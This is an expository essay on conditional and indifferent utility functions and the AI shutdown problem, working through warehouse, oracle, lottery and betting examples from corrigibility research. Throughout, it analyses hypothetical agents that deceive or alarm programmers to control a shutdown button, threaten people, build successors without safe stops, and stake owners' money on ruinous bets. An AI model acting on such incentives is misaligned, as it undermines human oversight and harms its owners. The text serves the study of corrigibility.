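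The odds at which ignored worlds start to determine a choice depend on the stakes in each kind of world. Suppose the warehouse agent's utility in a fire is one millionth of the money gained. If the stakes were equal, a fire would have to be more than a million times as likely as no fire to determine the choice, and after the camera shows flames it is only about 86,000 times as likely. But calling the fire brigade gains £49,000 if there is a fire and loses only £1,000 otherwise. After weighting by the odds and the one-millionth factor, the £49,000 counts as much as a gain of about £4,200 in the counted worlds, so the agent calls. It also sends the guard after the imaginary intruder, because the £1,900 gain in the counted worlds outweighs a loss in the ignored ones that counts as only about £9.

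If X is rare, the ignored worlds can have more influence than the others before any evidence arrives. For the oracle whose channel erases one answer in a billion, a slope of one in a million gives the worlds where somebody reads the answer about a thousand times the influence of the worlds where it is erased.

Learned utility functions are a likely source of such slopes. If the learned values can be wrong by up to η in either direction, an error can change the apparent difference between two actions by 2η. The oracle's better draft is worth only 0.3 billionths of a point more than the other, so the oracle is certain to choose it only if η is below 0.15 billionths. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves a related result for an agent that maximises a weighted sum of five scores, with deference to people weighted most heavily and usefulness at its task least.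 If that agent's utility and planning are slightly wrong, the probability of a safety failure in a single decision is at most a constant times the error, and the constant grows as the gaps between the priorities shrink. In a conditional utility with a rare X, the differences that should guide the agent are tiny, so even a very small error can change its choice.

### A condition that comes in degrees

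In Armstrong and O'Rourke's concert model, the indicator of a staff check is often a fraction. A penalty at the door proves that staff checked the guest, so the indicator becomes 1. If the robot asks for identification, it makes no mistake for staff to correct, so the indicator stays at 1/100. The robot's one-point penalty for asking then counts as a hundredth of a point in the conditional reward. Theorem 13 still holds exactly, because 1/100 is the true probability of a check.

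A vague condition also produces fractions, but they need not be probabilities. Suppose a pile of rags is smouldering in the warehouse. It isn't clear whether this counts as "no fire", so the designer gives such histories an indicator of 0.1. If the agent can't affect the indicator's expected value, the as-if weight of a complete history h is proportional to

P(h | e) × I_X(h)

A history with smouldering rags therefore gets a tenth of the weight of an equally probable history with no fire at all.

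Suppose smouldering rags and an open fire each have a probability of 0.001, and the probability of neither is 0.998. At first the as-if weight on smouldering rags is only about one in ten thousand. A heat sensor then gives a reading that has a probability of 0.9 in either kind of fire and one in a million otherwise. The agent now believes smouldering rags and an open fire are about equally likely. But its as-if weight is about 99% on smouldering rags and still zero on an open fire, so it sends someone with a bucket of water.

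In general, borderline histories with an indicator of s outweigh the clear cases of X once they are more than 1/s times as probable. This may improve the agent's behaviour, since smouldering rags resemble an open fire more than an intruder with faked footage does. But the designer chose 0.1 to describe how well the rags fit the words "no fire", and a bucket of water may not be a good response to the real situation.

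A trained classifier that scores histories for X would cause a similar problem, because such classifiers seldom output exactly zero. If an obvious fire scores s, the agent's utility there is s × u + (1 − s) × c, which equals c + s × (u − c), so the residual slope d is s. If fires score one in ten thousand and nights without a fire score close to one, the alarm and the flames together would raise the as-if weight on a fire to about 90%.

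### A mistaken test for the condition

The agent's utility depends on the condition as coded, even if the designer meant something else. Suppose the code treats "no fire" as "the fire log is empty in the morning", and the agent can't affect the log. If the log misses one fire in ten thousand, the worlds with those unlogged fires count in full. Once the alarm has sounded and the agent has seen flames, it again acts as if a fire were about 90% likely.

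This agent behaves differently from the one with the classifier, though, because every fire it takes into account is one that the log missed. If the log usually fails because the network is down, the agent acts as if the network is down. It might send a messenger to the fire station instead of an electronic alert, even though it knows the network is probably working.

A rare X requires an even more accurate test. Suppose X has a probability of one in a billion and the code wrongly accepts one ignored world in a million. The wrongly accepted worlds are then about a thousand times as probable as the worlds where X occurs, so they have 99.9% of the as-if weight before the agent has observed anything.

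Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, warn that capable systems will find solutions that fit the letter of a specification but not its intention. In one experiment they mention, an evolutionary program had to design an oscillator, but one of its designs used circuit-board tracks as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. The program found this loophole by searching through designs, but a conditional agent can end up relying on a loophole without any search, because evidence may rule out all the worlds where the test works as intended.

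### Successors and modified selves

Even with an exactly constant utility and a perfect test for X, the agent can leave behind other systems that act in the ignored worlds. Suppose the owner asks the warehouse agent to write software for the forklifts. One version moves the forklifts away from the exits when a fire starts. The other does nothing about fires and costs a penny less to run, so the agent chooses it. If both cost the same, the agent would have no reason to prefer either, even if the second version drove the forklifts into the exits in a fire.

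An agent whose options are all tied may behave aimlessly, but its successor can have a definite goal. The original agent would not object to a successor that worked hard for its owner on ordinary nights but did everything it could to spread a fire if one broke out.

Soares and colleagues prove a similar result for an agent with a shutdown button. Their agent has one utility function for normal operation and another that rewards shutting down when someone presses the button. An adjustment makes its expected utility the same whether or not someone presses the button. In their example, the agent is about to write software for heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machinery stop safely when someone presses the button takes extra effort, which lowers the agent's utility in normal operation by ε. The agent will not make this effort, however small ε is and however much harm the machinery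 might do.

The adjustment causes this. If the agent leaves out the safe stop, its shutdown utility falls by some amount δ, but the adjustment restores all of δ and adds ε to match the gain in normal operation. The agent therefore expects to be better off by ε even if someone presses the button. It would still shut itself down, but the machinery might keep running. Soares and colleagues add that Armstrong's version of indifference at the time avoided this failure, though it still led agents to take bad gambles. A conditional utility has the same failure even without an adjustment, because the agent loses nothing in the ignored worlds by leaving out the safe stop.

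The same neglect affects an agent that modifies itself. Armstrong thought in 2010 that an AI with an indifferent utility function would normally replace it only with another indifferent one. He gave the exception of another agent threatening to blow up AIs with such functions. He also warned that the AI might change its utility in worlds his adjustment did not cover, for example by placing more value on defecting there. He proposed keeping the adjustment in one central piece of code that people could easily check. Such a check could confirm that a conditional agent's new utility function was still constant in the ignored worlds, but it would not make the agent's behaviour there any safer.

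Some successors will be exact copies, since copying a program is easy, and these are no worse than the original. For other successors, the designer could rely on a program's text being the same in counted and ignored worlds. The agent's utility in the counted worlds could include a penalty for writing programs that would behave badly in a fire, but such programs are difficult to recognise. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) similarly aims to give an AI a goal that accepts correction and does not lead it to create agents that resist correction. Its formal definition assumes a known set of actions that create the wrong kind of agent.

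### Adding a small slope on purpose

A designer could also deliberately give the agent a small slope in the ignored worlds, using a v that rewards something harmless, such as stopping and calling for help. If the agent became certain that X was false, it would then have a reason to stop and call for help instead of being indifferent between its options. It would also have some reason to spend money on well-behaved successors.

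The example of the factory crew and the noisy wire shows how well this can work. Without a slope, the first AI refuses to pay a penny for a contract that will almost certainly save £3,000. Suppose its utility in worlds without a miracle is d times the money gained, and the probability of a miracle is one in a billion. The contract is worth buying for a penny if d is above about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, and the crew is still worth hiring if d is below about 4 × 10⁻⁹. Between these values, the first AI hires the crew and buys the right to cancel. Once "ON" arrives, the ignored worlds determine its choices, but this does no harm because the same actions are best with or without a miracle.

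To choose d, the designer has to know the probability of X, which in a real gas would be far below one in a billion. How small d must be also depends on the stakes. Suppose the oracle could gain a million times as much in v by persuading a reader to release it as it gains in u from the better draft. With an erasure rate of one in a billion, d would have to be below about 10⁻¹⁵ to stop the oracle from trying.

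Nayebi limits the task utility and gives the higher priorities enough weight to outweigh it. This works because the score for the top priority depends directly on what the agent does, such as whether it waits for a person's decision. But in a conditional utility, the probability of X multiplies the stakes in the counted worlds, and evidence can make this probability arbitrarily small, so no fixed d is small enough to stay unimportant whatever the agent observes.

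If an agent keeps receiving evidence, the choice of d therefore determines when it stops acting on the false assumption. With d at one in a million, the warehouse agent calls the fire brigade once a fire is about 20,000 times as likely as no fire. This is probably better than never calling, although an ordinary money-maximiser would call much sooner.

A small d also doesn't moderate the agent after the crossover. Once X is certainly false, d multiplies every remaining difference in utility equally, so it doesn't change which action is best, just as the probability of X didn't before. The agent then pursues v as hard as it would with a slope of one, so the designer needs a v that is safe to maximise without restraint. Even a v that rewards shutting down may not be safe. Soares and colleagues ask whether an AI in charge of a building site should stop its machinery at once, which might endanger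 people nearby, or spend days dismantling what it has built. They also note that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour at any cost might waste valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

A designer who only wants to settle ties can use v as a tie-breaker. Hudson does something similar with a small constant bonus. The AI can refuse changes to its goal without penalty, and its reward for any action is what the action would be worth if it refused, plus the bonus if it accepts. Because the bonus is the same whatever else the AI does, it settles whether the AI accepts the change without affecting its other choices. In Hudson's example, an AI could make a detour to press a button that blocks shutdown requests. It has no reason to, since the detour takes time and it can already refuse without penalty. But Hudson notes that the AI has no strict incentive to avoid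 blocking changes in ways that have no downside for it, so people should make sure that interference has at least a small downside.

A conditional agent with a tie-breaker would choose the safer forklift software if both versions cost the same, but it would not pay the extra penny. It would call for help once X was impossible, but not while X still had a probability of one in a trillion. A slope handles both cases, but it gives v real influence earlier. The slope is worth using if the designer can find a suitable v and accepts that the agent will eventually abandon the false assumption. Otherwise the tie-breaker is safer, because it can never override u in the counted worlds.

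The forum post *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* describes attaching the second utility function to another rare event instead of giving it weight in all the ignored worlds. A hidden three-sided die determines how a shutdown button works. On one rare result, the button can't go down, and the agent's utility is q times its normal utility function. On an equally rare result, the button goes down by itself, and the agent's utility is (1 − q) times a shutdown utility function. On the third result, which is almost certain, people control the button and the agent's utility is zero.

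If q is very close to one, the agent pays almost no attention to shutdown beforehand. But once it sees the button go down, the die's first result is ruled out, and the only counted worlds left are those where the shutdown function applies. The agent then follows that function, however small 1 − q is. It has no reason to press or guard the button, because the die alone decides what happens to the button in the counted worlds. But it does have a reason to manipulate people beforehand, since they might stop it some other way if the button failed. Christiano raised the same problem about the explosives.

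## When the agent can influence the event

With the hidden die, the agent can't change which worlds count, but few of the events that interest a designer are that well protected. An agent capable enough to need a shutdown button may also be able to disable the button, or to talk people into pressing it or leaving it alone. Armstrong and O'Rourke call such events riggable, and Theorem 13 doesn't cover them.

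### How the constant starts to matter

Let p(a) be the probability of X if the agent takes action a, and let m(a) be E[u | X, a], the average utility in the counted worlds. The conditional agent's expected utility is

EU(a) = p(a) × m(a) + (1 − p(a)) × c = c + p(a) × [m(a) − c]

As long as p(a) was the same for every action, c had no effect on the choice, but it does now that p(a) can vary. The agent gains by making X more likely if the counted worlds are worth more than c, and less likely if they are worth less.

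Suppose the warehouse agent can start and prevent fires, and a quiet night earns £100. With c at £1,000, the agent burns the warehouse down, because a fire is worth £900 more to it than a quiet night. With c at zero, it will pay up to 10p for a sprinkler that removes the 0.1% risk of fire. With c at minus £50,000, it will pay up to about £50 for the same sprinkler. The designer wanted it to pay nothing, because a separate system handles fires.

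Setting c at £100 removes the agent's incentive to interfere only while it expects to earn £100. If a customer cancels an order and the agent now expects to earn £80 that night, a fire becomes worth £20 more than carrying on. The agent can also plan for such news. Suppose it would earn £150 on half of all nights and £50 on the other half. If it starts a fire on every bad night, it gets £150 half the time and £100 the other half, an average of £125. An agent that can decide whether X happens after learning the value of u always gets the larger of u and c, so no fixed c between the best and worst outcomes will stop it from interfering.

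An agent that believed fires were impossible would instead maximise m(a) alone, so it would have no reason to start a fire for the sake of c. But it would have another weakness, which researchers discovered when they tried to design a safe shutdown button.

### A button with a fixed reward

In the model of Soares and colleagues, the agent acts, observes whether anyone has pressed a shutdown button, and acts again. Its normal utility function, u, may contain mistakes, and a second function, v, rewards shutting down. The programmers want the agent to maximise u unless someone presses the button, and to shut down if someone does. The agent should not try to prevent or cause a press, and any agents it builds should obey the button too.

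The simplest way to combine the functions is to use u if nobody presses the button and to give a fixed reward c for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the agent's work is worth 10 if it continues, and the probability of a press is 50%. The agent can deceive the programmers, which cuts the probability to 10%, or alarm them, which raises it to 90%. Either action makes its work worth one unit less. Leaving them alone is worth 5 + 0.5c. Deceiving them is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c, which is better if c is below 7.75. Alarming them is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c, which is better if c is above 10.25.

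Soares and colleagues prove that such thresholds always exist for manipulative actions of this kind. An agent with too high a reward might do harm on purpose if that is needed to make people press the button. Between the thresholds, the agent behaves well only because manipulation itself reduces its utility. If that reduction falls from 1 to 0.01, c has to lie between 9.9775 and 10.0025.

A simulation in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) shows how delicate the balance is. An agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps and earns 2 for each petrol car it builds, until people press a button to end petrol production. After that, it loses 2 for each petrol car and earns a fixed amount for each electric car. If the agent doesn't lobby, people press the button after six steps. In any step, the agent can build nine cars instead of ten and use the spare effort to lobby for an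 earlier or later press. When electric cars earned 1.5 after the press, the agent lobbied for a delay, and when they earned 2.5, it lobbied for an earlier press. Among the values Holtman tried, the agent didn't lobby only when electric cars earned exactly 2.

### The compensating term

Soares and colleagues therefore let the reward for shutting down vary with what the agent has done. If someone presses the button, the agent gets v plus a compensating term

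f(a) = E[u | no press, a] − E[v | press, a]

where a is the agent's action before the button. The term pays the agent what it would have expected from carrying on, and takes away what it expects from shutting down. Its expected utility is

P(no press | a) × E[u | no press, a] + P(press | a) × (E[v | press, a] + f(a))

Putting in the definition of f(a) turns the last bracket into E[u | no press, a]. Both parts of the sum now contain the same average, and the two probabilities add up to one, so the total is just

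E[u | no press, a]

The probability of a press no longer appears in the agent's expected utility, so the agent will give up nothing to change it. If a press comes, f(a) is already fixed and can't affect the agent's next choice, so the agent maximises v and shuts down. In terms of conditional utility, X is "nobody presses the button", and c now varies with the agent's action so that it always equals the average utility in the counted worlds.

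The agent would also maximise E[u | no press, a] if it were certain that nobody would press the button. It has a reason to change the timing of presses, but not their frequency.

### Winning the lottery by shutting down

Benja Fallenstein, a co-author of the paper, showed this with a lottery ticket. In a version with invented numbers, the agent's ordinary work earns £100, and a £1 ticket has a one-in-ten-million chance of winning £1 million. The agent buys a ticket and builds a device that presses the shutdown button unless the ticket wins.

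The only worlds without a press are now those in which the agent wins, so E[u | no press, a] is £1,000,099, compared with £100 for doing its job without buying a ticket. The agent buys the ticket, loses, and shuts down. An agent with a fixed c of zero would not buy the ticket, because it would value the same plan at one ten-millionth of £1,000,099, or about 10p.

Researchers call this an "infinite improbability drive", after the spaceship engine in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. The agent acts as if it could make any unlikely event happen by arranging for the button to be pressed whenever the event doesn't happen. In a smaller example from Soares and colleagues, a coin toss gives the agent 10 for heads and nothing for tails. The agent values watching the toss at 5, but it values building a tiny arm that presses the button on tails at 10.

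An agent that can't reach its button might commit itself to doing damage after any bad news, so that people will press the button. If people tended to press it after what the agent regards as good news, the agent would have a reason to change the people. Soares and colleagues compare this to evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what the action is evidence for. Critics accuse that theory of recommending that people act to get good news rather than to improve the facts. Soares and colleagues suggest that some form of counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem, and leave the details to later work.

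### Armstrong's independent random event

Armstrong's 2010 proposal already avoided the lottery exploit, because it compares different worlds. In that proposal, the button sends a signal down a wire, and a random event very occasionally blocks it. The agent switches from u to v only if someone presses the button and the signal gets through. The compensation makes the agent indifferent between a signal that gets through and one that doesn't, instead of between a press and no press. Its expected utility becomes

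P(no press | a) × E[u | no press, a] + P(press | a) × E[u | press, signal blocked, a]

Worlds where the button is pressed still count here, but the agent plans as if the signal will fail in all of them. If its ticket loses and the device presses the button, the agent plans to keep working, which leaves it with £99. The tiny chance of winning raises the plan's value to about £99.10. Working without a ticket is worth £100, so the agent doesn't buy one.

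Fallenstein found no way to rebuild the exploit when the blocking is independent of everything else and the agent can't influence it, but left open whether anyone could prove that none exists. In this simple model the reason is fairly clear. If the blocking is independent of the lottery, ignoring the worlds where the signal gets through doesn't change the odds of winning. It distorts only the odds of the blocking itself, although other people can still use that to offer the agent ruinous bets.

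If the event isn't independent of the agent's actions, the exploit returns. The agent makes sure that someone presses the button, then rigs the wire so that the signal gets through unless its ticket wins.

### Replacing the event with one the agent can't rig

Armstrong and O'Rourke offer several ways of making an agent's reward depend on a riggable event without giving the agent a reason to rig it. The policy counterfactual replaces X with a new event Y, "X would have happened if the agent had followed a fixed default policy from the start". Its indicator after a history h is

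I_Y(h) = Σ P(s | h) × P(X | s, default policy)

where the sum runs over the possible starting states s of the world. The agent's actions can help it to find out which starting state it was in, but they can't alter that state. Y is therefore unriggable, and it also has the stronger property of being uninfluenceable. The default policy can be a bad one, since nobody has to carry it out. For the concert robot, a default of asking everyone for identification turns "has a wristband" into "is an adult".

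This works poorly for a shutdown button. Suppose the default policy is to do nothing. If the agent does something dangerous and people rush to press the button, they probably would not have pressed it had the agent done nothing, so Y is probably false and the agent carries on. Armstrong and O'Rourke say the method is unsuitable when people want to use X to control what the agent actually does.

For that purpose they propose the causal counterfactual, with its two unriggable auxiliary events. Let X be "someone presses the button", with reward R₁ after a press and R₀ otherwise. The auxiliary event Y₁ must never be more probable than X would be if the agent did all it could to prevent a press. Y₀ must never be more probable than "not X" would be if the agent did all it could to cause one. The agent then maximises

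I_Y₁ × R₁ + I_Y₀ × R₀

Before a press, the agent weighs the two rewards in proportions that it can't change. Once a press is certain no matter what the agent does, the limit on Y₀ falls to zero, and only R₁ affects the agent's choices. The hidden three-sided die works this way.

### Paying the agent at the moment of change

The other repair keeps the idea of compensation but calculates it later. Suppose the agent is to pursue a reward R until some time and R′ afterwards. Just after the change it receives a single corrective reward

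C = V*(R | h) − V(R′ | h)

where V*(R | h) is the most it could still have expected from the old reward after the history h, and V(R′ | h) is what it expects from the new one. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the agent pursues R as well as it can until the change, including by making long-term plans, and pursues R′ as well as it can afterwards.

The history h includes any bad luck the agent has already had. If the same payment accompanies a press of the shutdown button, and the agent has a device that presses the button after its ticket loses, the agent gets compensation for a future with a losing ticket, which is worth £99. Under the 2015 term, it would have received the average over worlds without a press, where the ticket always wins.

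The arrangement isn't stable, however. After the change the agent can expect V(R′ | h) + C, which equals V*(R | h), so an agent that deleted the corrective reward would neither gain nor lose. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest subtracting only (1 − ε) times V(R′ | h), for some small ε. The total is then V*(R | h) + ε × V(R′ | h), which gives the agent a slight reason to keep the arrangement if V(R′ | h) is positive. They say the agent will probably behave as before in other respects. The extra term acts like the small slopes of the previous section. If the agent expects £1,000 from the new reward and ε is one in a thousand, it will spend up to £1 on preparing for the change. It will also spend up to £1 on bringing the change about, if it can.

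### Alice and Bob in London

In 2025 a commenter on a discussion of the shutdown problem illustrated this kind of correction with a story. Bob is walking through London to Tower Bridge. When he arrives, he gets £1 for every minute left until midnight, so he hurries. He carries a radio receiver. Alice is walking around the city on her own errands, carrying a transmitter with a button.

Bob's goal changes when the button is pressed, whether Alice presses it, Bob grabs the transmitter and presses it, or Alice bumps into something. He then gets nothing for reaching Tower Bridge and must go to St Paul's Cathedral instead. At that moment the device calculates how long Bob should take to reach each place from where he is, and adjusts his pay so that he expects the same amount as before. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 minutes from the cathedral, it adds £10. At ten o'clock, for example,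 he expected £100 at the bridge and now expects £90 plus the added £10 at the cathedral.

Bob therefore has no reason to seek or avoid the button. After a press he still hurries, because the adjustment is fixed and each minute he saves on the way to the cathedral earns him another £1. This works even when traffic changes, as long as the device uses the conditions and forecasts at the time of the press. The designer could list Bob's pay in advance for each time and place at which a press might come, or an actuary could work it out afterwards, so the button itself doesn't have to calculate anything.

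But Bob will not prepare for a change. Suppose a route that takes one minute longer would bring him close to both places, in case Alice presses the button. He won't take it, even if it is only one second longer, because the detour loses him money if she doesn't press, and if she does, being 15 minutes nearer to the cathedral only makes the adjustment £15 smaller. This remains true if Alice is almost certain to press, so Bob may spend most of the evening walking away from the place where he will have to go.

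The device also has to use Bob's own expectations. If it allows 30 minutes for the walk to the cathedral but Bob knows a short cut that takes 25, a press is worth £5 to him, so he has a reason to go looking for Alice.

### Whether the repaired agent has an "injured belief system"

The commenter was replying to a passage from the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. In the passage, an imaginary computer scientist proposes one fix after another for the shutdown button. Scaling u and v so that the AI expects the same utility from each works only until a setback makes shutting down look better. The next fix amounts to planting a false belief about the button, and the AI would then terrify its user into pressing it after every setback. In the AI's "injured belief system" a press is impossible, so if setbacks always lead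 to presses, setbacks are impossible too.

This accurately describes the 2015 compensating term, but it doesn't fit Bob. If Bob takes a wrong turn and loses 20 minutes, frightening Alice into pressing the button won't help him, because the device calculates his pay from where he is standing. The commenter held that the correction fully solves the narrow problem of swapping one goal for another at any moment without giving the AI a reason to control the swap. The idea turned out to be Armstrong's utility indifference with a known change that stops the agent from managing the news, and the commenter wondered why the book's material treats the problem as unsolved. A footnote in that material does limit the criticism to some of the proposals its authors have seen.

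The commenter is right about the narrow problem, at least if the device's estimates match the agent's. Bob resembles someone with a false belief, since he plans as if his goal will never change. But he acts as if a press would make no difference, while the agent with the 2015 term acts as if no press will happen, and only that agent can use a press to rid itself of bad luck.

Yudkowsky and Soares, however, wanted an AI that would preserve the code for swapping its goals and install the same button on every robot it built. Bob would build a robot without a receiver if that saved him a penny, just as the agent on the building site would leave out the safe stop. Yudkowsky and Soares also regret naming the problem after shutdown, because the button stood for any case in which an AI must get one more piece of information about its goals from the people it observes. A compensated agent has no reason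 either to mislead those people or to help them get the answer right. Armstrong and O'Rourke hoped later research would go beyond indifference, to agents that actively help the people correcting them.

### Planning in a world without the button

A designer can also build the false assumption explicitly into the agent's planning. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, gives an agent two models. The learning world represents the agent's real situation, including a working stop button. The planning world is a copy built from what the agent has learned, except that the button has no effect. The agent works out the best action in the planning world and performs it in the real world.

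People in the planning world may press the button, but the agent carries on as before, so it has no direct reason to prevent a press. It also can't use a press to escape a setback, because the setback remains. Two further safeguards in the design, also absent from the planning world, stop the agent after a set time or when its expected utility rises above a set limit. The limit is meant to catch an agent whose power is growing too fast for people to supervise.

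In a related design, people can send the agent a new reward function through a terminal. An ordinary planner that makes ten paperclips per step would instead try to type in a function worth 10^10000 per step, and would fight anyone who got in its way. Holtman's planner scores all its future steps with the current function, so it would gain nothing by typing in a new one and would lose ten paperclips. Holtman reports that this agent behaves exactly like one he had built earlier with a balancing term in its reward, but is much easier to understand. So the same behaviour can come from a change to the agent's values or from a deliberate error in the model it plans with.

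The agent can still have indirect incentives to interfere with the button. An agent that wants paperclips might consider threatening to kill everyone unless they help make paperclips. If people's reactions are modeled correctly in its planning world, the agent may find that the threat works better if it first blocks their access to the button. Holtman advises the people in charge to watch for this and to press the button before the agent reaches it. If the agent expects them to press it first every time, it has no reason to try to block their access.

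Holtman claims more for his 2020 design. He proves that a safety layer can satisfy all five requirements from the 2015 paper, including the one about successors, in a large class of worlds that contain nothing hostile enough to break it. In a revised version, he added that later work had identified an agent that met all five but still accepted correction less readily than people would like.

*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* also changes the model used for planning. It builds the agent out of subagents. One plans as if something had set the button to "unpressed" from outside, and the others each plan for a first press at a particular time. If a device would press the button after a losing ticket, learning that the button is unpressed is evidence of a win, but setting it to "unpressed" from outside gives no evidence about the ticket. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* concedes that such an agent may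 still make poor bets with others whose models are accurate.

### Which assumption has to go

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks what preferences an agent must have to leave the shutdown button alone. In his basic case, the agent can make a press more likely, make it less likely, or do neither, all without giving anything up. He proves that an agent meeting six conditions that seem modest will interfere whenever it prefers one state of the button to the other.

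Such preferences are hard to avoid. Suppose an agent discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run, which ends in an early shutdown, or a long one. Between runs of the same length, it always prefers the one with more facts. A short run can be paired with a long one in 36 ways. If the agent can compare any two options, and its preferences are transitive and don't depend on what else is available, it can lack a preference in at most six of these pairs. In at least 30, it wants the shutdown button either pressed or left unpressed.

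The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to prevent a shutdown. An agent that would give up 50 facts now to discover 101 later would also give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101. Since a useful agent has to be fairly patient, Thornley doubts that designers can rely on such sacrifices to deter it from interfering.

Agents with a compensating term escape these theorems because their preferences depend on what else is available. The value to Bob of walking to the cathedral depends on how quickly he could have reached the bridge, so the same walk would be worth less to him if roadworks had closed the way to the bridge before the press. Thornley sees some promise in this escape but points to the faults that Soares and colleagues found. He is exploring another, in which the agent can't compare every pair of options. An extra £1 a year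 settles the choice for someone who is indifferent between two jobs, but it may not for someone who can't rank them. An agent that similarly can't rank short runs against long ones could want more facts in either without caring which it gets. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* likewise holds that the behaviour people want from such an agent already implies incomplete preferences. One proposed way to train it is to lower its reward whenever it keeps choosing runs of the same length, so that it learns to choose between lengths at random.

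In *Shutdown seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) lets the agent have a preference about the button and makes shutdown its goal. In the simple model above, this means deliberately setting c very high. Barriers keep the agent from shutting down until it has done some useful work. The obvious danger is that the agent will alarm people into shutting it down sooner, but Goldstein expects that an agent that can reach its own button will just press it.

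Recent formal work has moved from removing the agent's motive to outweighing it. In a version published in February 2026, Nayebi proves that no single reward, added up over time, can satisfy all five of the 2015 requirements in every environment of a certain class. In these environments, the agent can shut down and earn nothing afterwards, and some catastrophes still give it a small reward. It can also rewrite its reward to give itself more than twice the normal maximum forever. The result depends heavily on this last option, since almost any agent that adds up rewards would take it.

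Nayebi's alternative is the ranked set of five scores described in the previous section. The top score gives the agent +1 for waiting for a person's decision and −1 for acting without one or for shutting itself down unasked. In a game with one round, the best policy is always to wait, tell the truth and leave the button working. Nayebi extends the guarantee to many rounds and to agents that create other agents, with a limit on the probability of failure. Unlike Bob, this agent has a positive reason to keep the button working.

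The guarantee depends on how well the five scores capture what people mean by deference, honesty and a working switch. Soares and colleagues objected in 2015 to penalties for deception, because an agent that still gains by deceiving people will search for methods that the definition misses. They compared such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil. Thornley similarly worries that agents trained to dislike interfering with the button might dislike only the methods that came up in training, or might interfere anyway when they find an unusually good opportunity. Nayebi also shows that if an attacker modifies his agent, no general procedure can determine whether the modified agent will ever resist correction, although people can still check its behaviour over a fixed number of steps.

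## Bets and sacrifices in ignored worlds

An agent with no influence over an event can still bet on it. Fallenstein, who devised the lottery exploit, raised this problem for Armstrong's 2010 proposal. In that proposal, the agent plans as if a rare random event will block every shutdown signal. Fallenstein set the true probability of a blocked signal at one in 10^100.

### The bet with the businessperson

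The agent knows that everyone else uses the true probability, so it finds a businessperson and proposes a deal. The agent will make sure someone presses its shutdown button. If the signal then gets through, the agent will give the businessperson everything it owns. If something blocks the signal, the businessperson will give the agent everything they own, which is ten times as much. The businessperson sees a practically certain profit and agrees. The signal gets through, and the agent loses all its money.

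The agent promises that someone will press the button because its planning is distorted only in worlds where someone does. Suppose it owns £1 million and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. If nobody does, the agent uses the true odds and expects to lose £1 million. If somebody does, it acts as if it will win £10 million. The average is a gain of £4.5 million, which rises to £10 million if the agent makes the press certain.

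An agent with a conditional utility can make the bet without a button. Suppose its utility is u, the amount of money it has, if something blocks the signal (event X), and a constant c if the signal gets through.

| Weights used | Weight on winning £10 million | Weight on losing £1 million | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probabilities | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | Almost 1 | About −£1 million |
| As-if weights | 1 | 0 | +£10 million |

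Accepting raises the agent's expected conditional utility by only 10⁻⁹³, but declining raises it by nothing, so the agent accepts.

The agent would accept far worse odds than ten to one, and would stake the same £1 million to win a penny. It has no reason to keep its stake small, because it pays only in worlds where money makes no difference to its utility. A tie-breaking preference for smaller stakes would help only until the businessperson asked for more, because the agent would give up its last pound for an extra penny in the counted worlds.

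The conditional agent behaves more strangely than the usual agents that chase tiny chances of vast rewards. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, by Beckstead and Thomas, calls a theory reckless if, for any sure payoff and any positive probability, it ranks that probability of some finite prize above the sure payoff. A theory that is reckless about years of happy life ranks a one-in-a-trillion chance of some immensely long life, with immediate death otherwise, above another hundred years for certain. But a reckless agent still needs a large enough prize. An ordinary money-maximiser would risk £1 million on Fallenstein's event only for a prize of more than £10¹⁰⁶. The conditional agent needs no such prize, but it makes this exception for one event only. It values a lottery ticket whose result has nothing to do with X at the ordinary odds.

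### Whether the agent is irrational

The agent makes no error in accepting the bet. It expects to lose the money and correctly believes that the loss won't reduce its utility. Baccelli gives a human parallel, a political expert who expects a certain candidate to win an election. She would still stake anything on his defeat, because she thinks his victory would be such a disaster that no payoff could matter to her afterwards.

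Milder versions of this attitude seem reasonable. In another of Baccelli's cases, Mr Smith would enjoy everything half as much if his wife died. If she is as likely to recover as to die, he will stake up to £2 on her recovery to win £1, as if the probability of recovery were two-thirds. If he would enjoy money only a thousandth as much after her death, he will stake up to £1,000, and if he wouldn't enjoy it at all, he will stake any sum. It is hard to see where on this scale he would become irrational. Baccelli also imagines a husband who would take fewer risks with money after his wife's death. His preferences violate one of Savage's axioms, but Baccelli argues that the axiom serves to make beliefs measurable, and that rationality doesn't require the same attitude to risk whatever happens.

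The conditional agent also won't accept a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens, because such a set would lose in the counted worlds too. Philosophers often argue that anyone who would accept a Dutch book is irrational, so the agent passes a common test of consistent betting. But the bets it does accept can lose in every ignored world, and the ignored worlds may be nearly all of them.

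The bet is objectionable because the money belongs to somebody else. If the political expert bets her own savings and loses, she loses only money she would no longer want. If she managed a client's savings the same way, she would ruin the client in the outcome she thought most likely. The agent's owner is in the client's position, because the owner will almost certainly live in an ignored world and will still need the money there.

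### How a planted false belief compares

An agent with the false belief that the signal will fail would take the same bet. Armstrong and O'Rourke's theorem guarantees this as long as neither agent can affect the signal, so in this respect the owner gains nothing by changing the agent's values instead of its beliefs.

The two agents differ in how the owner might prevent the loss. Showing the deceived agent records of the wire's reliability might change its mind. The conditional agent already agrees with the businessperson about the odds, so no evidence about the wire will dissuade it. But an owner who could read the conditional agent's beliefs directly would find an accurate forecast of the loss in time to cancel the deal. Reading the deceived agent's beliefs would give no such warning, because it expects a fortune.

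Collecting the winnings might also be difficult. If the signal seems to get through but some doubt remains, both agents will act as if the businessperson has faked the result. A careful businessperson would therefore ask the agent to give its stake to a third party in advance. Either agent would agree, since it acts as if it will get the stake back.

### Sacrifices without a betting partner

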